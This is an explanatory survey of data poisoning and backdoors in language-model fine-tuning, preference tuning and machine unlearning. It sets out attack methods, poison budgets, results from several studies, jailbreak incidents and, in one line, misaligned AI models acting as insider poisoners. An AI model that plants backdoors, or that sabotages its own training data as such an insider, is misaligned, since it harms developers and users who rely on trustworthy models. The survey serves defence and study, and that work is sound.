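# Data poisoning in fine-tuning and machine unlearning, and training methods that resist it

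## What are data poisoning, fine-tuning and machine unlearning?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which someone plants or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general language model to a particular job, such as answering customers' questions or sorting their reviews. It often relies on data that outsiders wrote, which gives attackers a chance to poison it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model already trained on them. Researchers first wanted it for privacy, but if it works, it could also remove the effects of poisoning.

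### Fine-tuning on answers and on preferences

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of pairs, each with a prompt and the answer the developer wants. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as maximising the sum, over all pairs and all answer tokens, of the log-probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Poisoning works because this sum has no term for whether an answer is good, so the model moves towards whatever the pairs contain. Fine-tuning on instructions for many different tasks is usually called instruction tuning. Developers build instruction sets by pooling existing datasets, having another language model write the pairs, or writing them by hand.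 *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) identifies human-annotated and open-source data as the part exposed to poisoning.

Preference tuning instead starts from comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as starting with supervised fine-tuning. The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that scores answers, on the assumption that answer A beats answer B with probability exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)). Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people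 preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to supervised learning. In either method, a poisoned example is a comparison that someone planted or altered, so an attacker can change which answer is marked as better as well as the text itself.

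### LoRA: training a small addition to a fixed model

A model's weights sit in large matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every entry in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it. The layer then computes with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the developer picks it far smaller than d or k. The pair B and A, across all the layers that have one, is the LoRA adapter; the untouched model underneath is the base model. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so that BA is zero and the adapted model begins identical to the base. Training then changes only A and B.

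*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in an adapter as the rank r times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, compared with their product for the full matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so the adapter has 131,072 trainable parameters, about 0.8% of the full matrix's total.

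Rank also limits what the correction can do. A maps the layer's 4096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B maps those 16 numbers to 4096 outputs, so the adapter can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. This limit doesn't rule out poisoning, because even a very low rank can be enough to learn a task. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough on GPT-3, where the full dimension is 12,288.

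Adapters are also easy to store, swap and share. In the same work, a rank-4 adapter on two kinds of attention matrix cut the size of a saved GPT-3 fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add BA to W and leave it there, or subtract it later to recover the base model and add a different adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open sharing of adapters is now common. Someone who uses a downloaded adapter is exposed to the effects of its training data, which they may never see.

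### Kinds of poisoning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier to label hotel reviews as positive or negative, using 10,000 labelled reviews. A poisoned example is any review in that set that an attacker planted or altered to change what the classifier does. The poison budget is the number of reviews the attacker controls, or their share of the set. An attacker who controls 100 of the 10,000 reviews has a budget of 1%, but the same 100 reviews would be only 0.01% of a set of one million. Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that changing fewer than a stated number of training examples could not alter a given output.

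Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. For example, an attacker might scatter wrong labels through the training reviews so that the classifier makes mistakes on all kinds of hotels. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this availability poisoning because the model may become too poor to use. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) calls it indiscriminate. NIST notes that developers can usually detect it by watching for a drop in ordinary performance measures.

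In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's output only on particular inputs or tasks. For example, a poisoned classifier might label one guest's scathing review of a hotel as positive but handle all other reviews as before, so its overall accuracy barely changes. The input needs no special cue, but the attacker has to choose the target beforehand.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Here, any review containing a certain odd word is classified as positive, even if the guest is angry. The attacker does not need to know the future inputs, because the same word works in all of them. Li and colleagues report other kinds of trigger, such as long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, and suggest thinking of triggers as "a class of conditional patterns rather than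 a single string".

The literature does not consistently distinguish targeted poisoning from backdoors. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, contrast untargeted poisoning with "targeted backdoor poisoning", and Pawelczyk and colleagues evaluate a trigger-word attack using a measure of targeted poisoning. The useful test for a backdoor is whether a cue switches the behaviour on.

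In clean-label poisoning, which can serve any of these aims, the planted examples look correctly labelled. Each planted review is from a guest who really was pleased, and is labelled "positive". But the reviews also share some feature, such as an unusual word, which the classifier wrongly learns to treat as a sign of praise. For a model that writes text, the answer in the training pair plays the part of the label. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that such examples get past human checkers, and would still work if the victim relabelled them. However, NIST observes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can falsify the labels.

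### Measuring a poisoned model

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. To measure it for a backdoor, the tester first adds the trigger to the inputs. An effective backdoor scores high on both, so a developer who measures only clean accuracy will miss it.

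The attack success rate depends on which inputs the tester counts. Li and colleagues count only inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger and whose correct label differs from the one the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants reviews labeled positive, and the test set holds 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. The poisoned classifier correctly labels all of the positive reviews and 450 of the negative ones, for a clean accuracy of 95%. When the tester adds the trigger to those 450 negative reviews, 405 of them flip to positive, so the attack success rate is 90%. A tester who added the trigger to all 1,000 reviews and counted every positive label would report about 95%. By that count, a classifier with the same accuracy and no backdoor would score 55%.

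Other attacks require different measures. Pawelczyk and colleagues judge untargeted poisoning by test accuracy. For language models that should refuse harmful requests, Li and colleagues define attack success as one minus the refusal rate, and detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Results of 90% from two studies may therefore describe quite different things.

### Early history

Data poisoning is older than language models. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a standard type of classifier trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they display, adding one poisoned image to 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017)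 introduced backdoors in *BadNets*. Their traffic-sign classifiers read more than 90% of stop signs bearing a certain sticker as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on ordinary images was 87–90%, against 90% for an unpoisoned model. Wan and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to instruction tuning. As few as 100 poisoned examples could change how a model treated a chosen phrase, even on tasks whose training data the attacker had not touched, without reducing accuracy on regular inputs. The largest of these models had 11 billion parameters and belonged to the T5 family of language models, so the figures are a poor guide to how easily a 2026 model can be poisoned.

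### Machine unlearning

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. Most of the early work responded to the European right to be forgotten, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). A person may ask for their data to be deleted after a model has trained on it, but deleting the file does not change the model's weights. The same problem arises in copyright and licensing disputes, and when some of the training data turns out to be bad, whether by accident or because someone poisoned it.

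The forget set is the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is all the other training examples. The obvious way to remove that influence is to retrain from scratch on the retain set alone, and the field judges unlearning against this standard. Exact unlearning is any procedure that produces the same result as that retraining. Because training involves chance (random starting values, a random order of examples), "the same result" means the same probability distribution over finished models, rather than identical weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes an exact method called SISA that needs less computation than full retraining. SISA confines each example's influence to one shard of the data from the outset, so the developer doesn't have to retrain everything after a deletion.

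Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write in *Position* that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Most methods instead use approximate unlearning, which updates the existing weights with less computation than retraining and should produce a model close to the retrained one. One common definition of "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may depend on any one person's data. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning yields a model in the set must be at most exp(ε) times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Many methods in practical use are heuristics with no such bound.

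Exact unlearning is easier when the forget set was used only to train a LoRA adapter. The base model never trained on that data, so the developer needs only one fine-tuning run to replace the adapter with a new one trained on the retain set.

A model that has properly unlearned an example may still classify it correctly, so checking that the model fails on the forget set is the wrong test of unlearning. A classifier retrained without one glowing hotel review will still call that review positive, because it learns what praise looks like from thousands of others. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish an example's influence on the model's output for that same example from its cross-influence, which is its effect on the output for other examples. Backdoor poison does its harm through cross-influence, because the planted reviews change how the model classifies later reviews that contain the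 trigger. A model could therefore fail on every planted review and still have a working backdoor.

Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that much of what researchers call unlearning in language models should not be called that. Training a model to refuse questions about a subject, or to make certain phrases less likely, changes its outputs on the prompts researchers tried, but this does not show that the model resembles one that never trained on the data. They cite cases where a little further fine-tuning brought back the supposedly forgotten material. Their objection matters more for removing poison than for most other uses of unlearning, because a backdoor is designed to stay hidden under ordinary prompts.

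The standard definition of unlearning also falls short when a developer has found only some of the bad data. Suppose the hotel classifier's developer finds 60 of the 100 poisoned reviews and removes them by exact unlearning. By definition, the resulting model has still trained on the other 40, and the backdoor may well survive. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this successful "untraining", the removal of the listed examples, and keep the word "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent. The two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every instance of that behaviour. The developer here faces a harder task called corrective unlearning, which means removing the effect of bad data after identifying only part of it.

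## How does poisoned data get into a fine-tuning pipeline?

Several parties often handle fine-tuning data before training, and the base model may come from a stranger too. Suppose a hotel company builds an assistant to answer its guests. It downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on a public instruction set and its own chat logs, pays annotators to compare answers, and later deletes guests' records on request. Outsiders could tamper with the assistant at any of these steps.

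### From the source to the trained model

Poisoned data can enter most easily through public instruction sets. Li and colleagues note that organisations typically gather instruction data through crowdsourcing or open-source communities, and have trouble vetting it. A malicious contributor controls only the examples they submit, but can use them for subtle attacks. In Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack described in the survey, the trigger is a topic rather than a word. For example, the poisoned model might answer any question about a certain politician as if the prompt had also asked for a negative portrayal.

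Some fine-tuning data is generated by models rather than people. Developers train agents, which are models that use tools and websites, on recordings of earlier agents. An attacker who controls a web page can put material there for the recording process to collect. Li and colleagues describe a study by Boisvert and colleagues in which tampering with a tiny share of the recordings planted a backdoor and made the agent better at its tasks. A developer could easily take that improvement as a sign that training had gone well.

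In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains its own closed model on a file that the customer uploads. The customer may unknowingly include someone else's poisoned examples, or may be an attacker trying to remove the safety training from a model whose weights they can't access. The survey describes an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on GPT-4, using disguised training data that got past both data screening and a safety evaluation after training.

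Annotators can poison the preference labels they supply. Swapping labels is not enough to plant a backdoor, though, because the trigger also has to appear in the prompts.

The publisher of a base model has much more control because they can change its weights directly. Li and colleagues describe one method that needed only about 15 samples to write a backdoor into a model, and another whose backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model. But in the survey's own tests, weight-editing attacks lost much of their effect on newer open models, and the dormant backdoor has worked only in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The person downloading a model can at least inspect it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner that looks for properties backdoored models share. Downloaded adapters carry similar risks.

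Insiders may be able to tamper at several points. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, consider them the most capable attackers because they have direct access to the datasets and the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The paper counts both employees and misaligned AI models as possible insiders.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the defender can see |
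|---|---|---|
| Open or crowdsourced instruction sets | The prompts and answers they contribute | Every example, and sometimes its contributor, but not which examples are poisoned |
| Customer data in a fine-tuning service | The whole uploaded file, and any training settings the service offers | The file, the training run and the finished model, but not the customer's intentions |
| Preference labels | Which answer counts as better, and sometimes the prompts and answers too | Every comparison, and disagreements if several people label the same pair |
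| Downloaded base models | All the weights, up to the moment of release | The weights and the model's behaviour, but rarely all the training data |
| Downloaded adapters | The adapter's weights | The adapter's weights and its effect on the base model, but rarely its training data |
| Deletion requests | Which examples the developer has to remove, and possibly what those examples say | The request, and the original examples if the developer kept them |

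### Four kinds of attacker access

Li and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can reach:

- **Training data.** The attacker can add malicious examples but has no direct access to the weights. Most of the literature assumes this.
- **Model weights.** The attacker can read and change the parameters themselves.
- **Adapter distribution.** The attacker publishes a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform and needs no part in anyone else's training.
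- **A fine-tuning interface.** The attacker can only upload data to a service and observe the output of the resulting model.

Someone whose only power is to request deletions doesn't fit any of the four, although they too can influence the finished model.

Defenders also differ in how much of the model they can access. Some have all the weights, some only the adapter's weights, some only token probabilities, and some only the final text. Less access generally makes detection and repair harder. Defenders usually know neither the trigger nor which examples are poisoned, so many methods rely on extra material, such as a small set of harmful requests paired with safe answers. Li and colleagues warn that a defence can fail or even backfire if the harmful behaviour in that material differs from what the attacker planted. For instance, a method built around dangerous requests may have no effect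 on a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular brand.

### A hidden backdoor or a general loss of safety training

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety without planting a backdoor. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for cases where a model departs significantly from its original safety policy without needing a trigger. The model may start to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. One attack can cause both drift and a backdoor.

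A developer can look for drift by comparing the model's refusals of ordinary harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning, but a backdoored model can pass this test.

Drift is also poor evidence of an attack. In the survey's experiments, harmless fine-tuning examples could weaken the safety training of instruction-tuned models, so the hotel company might cause drift with its own unpoisoned chat logs. An attacker can also exploit this effect, using data that would pass an inspection for harmful content. Li and colleagues report an attack by Xie and colleagues that used ten harmless question-and-answer pairs and worked about as well as openly malicious fine-tuning.

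### Poisoning both the fine-tuning and the preference data

Most studies poison one dataset and test the model straight afterwards, but real models usually go through several stages of training. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) examined how poison in two of these stages interacts. The attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen entity in a particular tone, and a reward model picked the best of several answers. If only the reward model was poisoned, the attack was likely to work only when the clean language model already mentioned the entity in more than 5.3% of its answers. If only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the reward model had to favour the poisoned answers more than 82.8% of the time, which a clean reward model was unlikely to do. *Best-of-Venom* therefore suggests getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least getting the two datasets from different sources.

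*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The team tested Meta's Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Supervised fine-tuning used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker could poison a share of those 4,500, so a fine-tuning budget of 2% meant 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the full set. Preference tuning used a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons. There, the attacker added the backdoor's trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The team then counted how many of the models' answers to 250 held-out harmful questions complied.

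Before preference tuning, the 2% budget gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference tuning with either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF) then brought the rate close to zero in all four models. A developer who tested only for poison in the fine-tuning data would conclude that later training had removed its effect.

That conclusion fails if the same attacker also reaches the preference data. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO:

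| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two effects additive, since poison in each dataset raises the success rate, and report that splitting a fixed budget between the datasets works better than putting it all in one. The evidence for splitting is rather weak. The gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 questions out of 250, and the "fixed budget" of 1.5% adds percentages of two different datasets, so it isn't a fixed number of examples. The table shows more clearly that preference poison raises the success rate much more than the same percentage of poison in the other dataset, and that preference poison alone is weak only at small budgets.

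With PPO, the attack needed both parts. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons or 2% of the refusal examples achieved almost nothing alone, but doing both largely succeeded in the three larger models. Qwen3 1.7B resisted even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The attack probably needs both parts because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. The fine-tuning poison makes harmful answers to triggered prompts more common, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces them. The 5.3% threshold in *Best-of-Venom* fits this explanation.

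The paper's strong results come from a single attacker who used the same trigger in both datasets, although the paper presents its findings as a warning about multiple attackers. The team also tested two attackers with different triggers on Llama-3, poisoning 1% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO pairs. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, with 3% of comparisons poisoned, neither trigger had much effect. Attackers who independently poison the same pipeline therefore seem much less dangerous than one attacker with access to both datasets, or two who agree on a trigger.

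The order of training stages also affects whether a backdoor survives. The team found that a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so well that a poisoned reward model could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, persisted into PPO. This makes it risky for the hotel company to take instruction data and preference labels from the same contractor, even if each dataset looks harmless when tested separately. Some reinforcement learning avoids preference labels by checking answers automatically, for instance against the solution to a maths problem. That closes one entry point, but the developer still has to trust the source of the problems.

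### Incidents outside the laboratory

Seven relevant episodes were reported in 2025 and 2026, and none is a confirmed case of poisoned fine-tuning data changing a deployed model. Two may have involved training data of some kind. Three affected answers that drew on live web searches, one is a campaign with unknown results, and one was ordinary malware. Other cases may exist, including unnoticed ones.

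The best-known claim is that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on Pliny the Liberator's public GitHub repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) infer this in *Poison in the Pipeline*, where they report that a prompt mentioning the jailbreaks made R1 drop its restrictions without searching the internet. The inference is plausible, but they did not have R1's training data or a version trained without the repository for comparison. Jailbreaks also work on models that nobody has poisoned. As the repository's owner, Pliny had an obvious interest in the result.

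In its retelling of this story, the security company Lakera adds that prompts were hidden in code comments, which the original post does not report. Lakera also lists an incident in which xAI's Grok 4 reportedly dropped its safeguards when users typed a short phrase associated with Pliny. It gives jailbreaks posted on X as the "likely cause", but offers no evidence from the training data.

Live search explains other episodes better than poisoned training data does. Lakera says that Pliny planted text online and later got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to retrieve it with its search tool and produce explicit rap lyrics. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a false web page about his own hot-dog-eating skills and found leading chatbots repeating its claims within 24 hours. That is too fast for an ordinary training cycle, which suggests that the chatbots looked the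 page up, despite Schneier's title. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a coordinated group got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. This also affected search answers, and there is no evidence that it changed a model's weights.

At least one campaign has openly tried to poison training data on a large scale. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how it asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers. This poisoning is untargeted and aimed at scraped data in general rather than fine-tuning sets. When the campaign began in January 2026, it was unclear how many sites would join or whether companies would filter the material out.

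An attacker could distribute a poisoned model by passing it off as another developer's release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The fake reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the download count. Its repository contained a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. People were evidently willing to run files from an impostor, but nobody has shown that the attackers poisoned a model.

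The evidence for concern therefore comes almost entirely from experiments in which researchers give themselves access that a real attacker would have to obtain. A practitioner quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* thinks that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be incredibly difficult, and that outside sources that reach a model through browsing or fine-tuning are easier targets. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden in normal use and large developers rarely publish the data outsiders would need to trace one.

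## How many poisoned examples are enough?

For simple backdoors, experiments published since 2025 have found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data. Fewer than a hundred can be enough in fine-tuning. Researchers used to state the amount needed for large models as a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training data. That implied that attacking a model trained on ten times as much data would take ten times as much poison, so the largest models would be the hardest to attack.

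### A constant number in pre-training

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

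The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when each word of a text is hard to predict from the words before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data. At 0.1%, the share assumed in an earlier study, an attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

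The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made the open model Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update). They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

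### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

For fine-tuning, the team tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The training sets combined harmless instructions, poisoned examples, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal. The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the amount of clean data.

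GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish its training method, so the reason is unclear. In a second test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor made the model answer in German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The earlier experiments on sequential poisoning also succeeded with 90 examples.

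Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula to fit their results. For Llama they obtained

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 0.86. According to this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four more poisoned ones for the same success rate. The formula for the German backdoor gives about five more. These formulas are better guides to the trend than to actual counts. The team warns that other formulas could fit about as well, and the one for the German backdoor predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, well below what the experiments found.

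Some training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training, while a block at the end worked only with about 100 examples or more. A block at the end did much worse if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the updates were tiny by then.

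One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. The original model had answered 95% of the questions on an easy science test correctly. Fine-tuning lowered this to 75% for the poisoned model and 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison, so the poisoned model looked like the better of the two.

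These backdoors only make a model produce gibberish, change language or stop refusing. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more examples.

### When thousands of examples are not enough

Even if one backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned examples, another kind of poisoning may take a different number. Li and colleagues compared two attacks on small models, both using an instruction set of 52,000 examples. One poisoned 1% of the set, or about 520 examples, to make the models insert a piece of code when a certain topic came up, and it succeeded in 64.5% to 71.5% of cases. The other poisoned 10%, or about 5,200 examples, to make the models mention a brand in answers to any prompt, but the brand appeared in only 4% to 7.4% of answers.

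The likely reason is competition from clean data. The brand attack competed with almost 47,000 clean examples in which the model answered similar prompts without mentioning the brand. A backdoor faces less competition because few clean examples contain its trigger. This would also explain why adding clean data did so little to weaken the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Ten examples in a thousand

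Targeted poisoning can work with even fewer examples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the poisoned model inserts a chosen kind of content into its answers on one task, such as writing poems, and behaves normally on others. The content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The team fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 poisoned ones.

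On the poem task, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% success in their most vulnerable configuration. Qwen-3-8B had the highest rate, at 91.5%, and Mistral-7B was the exception, at 57.1%. These rates are the highest of 16 configurations for each model, and the average over all configurations was 38.8%. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%.

The poison rarely affected other tasks. Sun and colleagues report average leakage below 0.5% across all models, but three models averaged more (0.74%, 1.33% and 1.38%), and the worst single configuration reached 6.6%. Scores on three standard capability tests changed by one percentage point on average, so the developer would not have noticed the poisoning from those tests.

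Several features of the attack made a large difference:

- **Repetition.** Mentioning the chosen content five times in each poisoned answer, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. For a fixed word or name, it rose from 26.0% to 57.7%.
- **Kind of content.** With five mentions, the models learned to include some year from a given range in 77.9% of poems, but some name from a given list in only 12.7%. The poison contained just seven different years, yet the models went on to use 39 on average, so they had learned the category rather than memorised the examples. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.
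- **Length.** With a single mention of a fixed item, success fell from 33.7% for answers of about 100 words to 11.4% for answers of about 1,000 words.
- **Task.** Poem prompts averaged three words, and the prompts for the two story tasks 35 and 56. Sun and colleagues suggest that longer prompts constrain the answer more and leave less room for planted content. With only three tasks, though, prompt length is hard to separate from everything else that differs between them.

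The developer's training choices also mattered. The main results come from LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave an average success rate of only 4.7%, though it also used one-tenth the learning rate. In a test on three models, computing the training loss on the prompt as well as the answer reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

The benchmark can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters, because the amount of clean data never changed. Doubling the number of poisoned examples to 20 on one of the story tasks raised the success rate, in one configuration from 4.8% to 28.6%, so a few more examples can make a large difference near the minimum.

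### How general damage grows with the poisoned share

Poison can also lower a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how this damage grows with ε, the share of training tokens that are poisoned. Their theory concerns pre-training, not fine-tuning. They define the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

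with both perplexities measured on clean text. In their experiments on models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number.

The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. It places the clean model at the bottom of a smooth bowl whose height represents the model's loss on clean text. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the height rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model of this kind allows only whole-number exponents, so the fractional ones must come from something less smooth.

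Their explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They work it out in a simplified linear model where the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extremes. The training procedure clips examples at a cut-off τ. A high cut-off preserves more of the rare information but also lets each poisoned example pull harder. Choosing τ to minimise the total damage gives two different laws, depending on how much data there is for each of the model's parameters (constants omitted):

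| Data per parameter | Damage at cut-off τ | Best cut-off | Damage at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | τ^(−q) + ετ² | ε^(−1/(q+2)) | ε^(q/(q+2)) |
| Ample | (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)² | ε^(−1/q) | ε^(2−2/q) |

With limited data, each parameter depends on only a few examples. Most parameters are unaffected by poison, but a proportion of roughly ε have too little clean data to outweigh it. Each of these has an error of size τ, so together they contribute roughly ετ² to the average squared error. With ample data, poison affects every parameter, but clean examples dilute its effect to ετ, which gives a squared error of ε²τ².

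If q is 2, the exponent is 0.5 with limited data and 1 with ample data. Filtering out 99% of the poison then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 with limited data and 100 with ample data, whereas the smooth theory would predict a factor of 10,000. Limited data is the more fragile case when q is above about 1.24, and ample data is more fragile when q is below that.

The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cut-off, because the model never fully learns the rarest patterns. Their argument requires several assumptions about training, and they don't expect the same law to hold for arbitrarily small shares of poison.

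The theory is consistent with the constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, because the theory is about general damage and their result is about backdoors. General damage shows up on clean text, where all the clean data competes with the poison, so it makes sense to measure the poison as a percentage of the data. A backdoor shows up only with its trigger, where little clean data competes with the poison, so the number of poisoned examples is more informative.

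### Are larger models easier to poison?

Studies disagree about how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that, with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many targeted inputs as one with 770 million parameters. But when the poisoning was meant to degrade performance in general, their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

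In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them (100 examples) poisoned. One dataset taught models to answer harmful questions, another to criticise a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The team scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and used the increase to measure susceptibility.

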